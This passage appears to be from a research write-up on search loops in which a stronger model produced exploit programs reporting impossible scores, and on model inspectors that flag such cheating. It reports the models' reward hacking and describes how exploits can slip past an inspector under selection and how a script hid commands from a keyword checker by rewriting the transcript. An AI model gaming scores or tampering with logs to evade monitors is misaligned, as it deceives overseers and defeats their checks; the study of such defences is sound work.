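| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Without inspection, the stronger model's search recorded scores above ten billion, so the exploits were real. The researchers removed them afterwards by discarding every score above 3. This gave the same best score as inspection did, and the search without inspection produced a third more programs for the same number of tokens. For the weaker model, which never cheated, inspection only used tokens that could have gone into more attempts.

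With the database available, the inspector flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best score was lower with inspection than without. The researchers conclude that inspection helps stronger models, but the best scores don't support this, and two runs on one problem are too few to settle the question. Inspection should be more useful where no simple rule can identify an impossible score.

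When the loop keeps only programs that pass inspection, it also selects for exploits that the inspector misses. In the condition with 7.8% flagged, the inspector caught about 26 programs per run. If an inspector has an independent 5% chance of missing each exploit, the chance that at least one of 26 gets through is 74%. Combining inspection with a limit on plausible scores would reduce this risk.

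Other evidence on inspectors is encouraging. In Ghosh's study, a model judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules applied to the recorded actions caught only 27 cheats. The judge also caught all 140 cheats in a scripted set, some with hidden code, and flagged none of 20 honest decoys. But no loop had selected those cheats for getting past the judge.

The judge also needs a reliable record. Ghosh showed that a script could hide two commands from a simple keyword checker by rewriting the transcript on the agent's own machine. A signed log kept outside the agent's reach still contained both commands.
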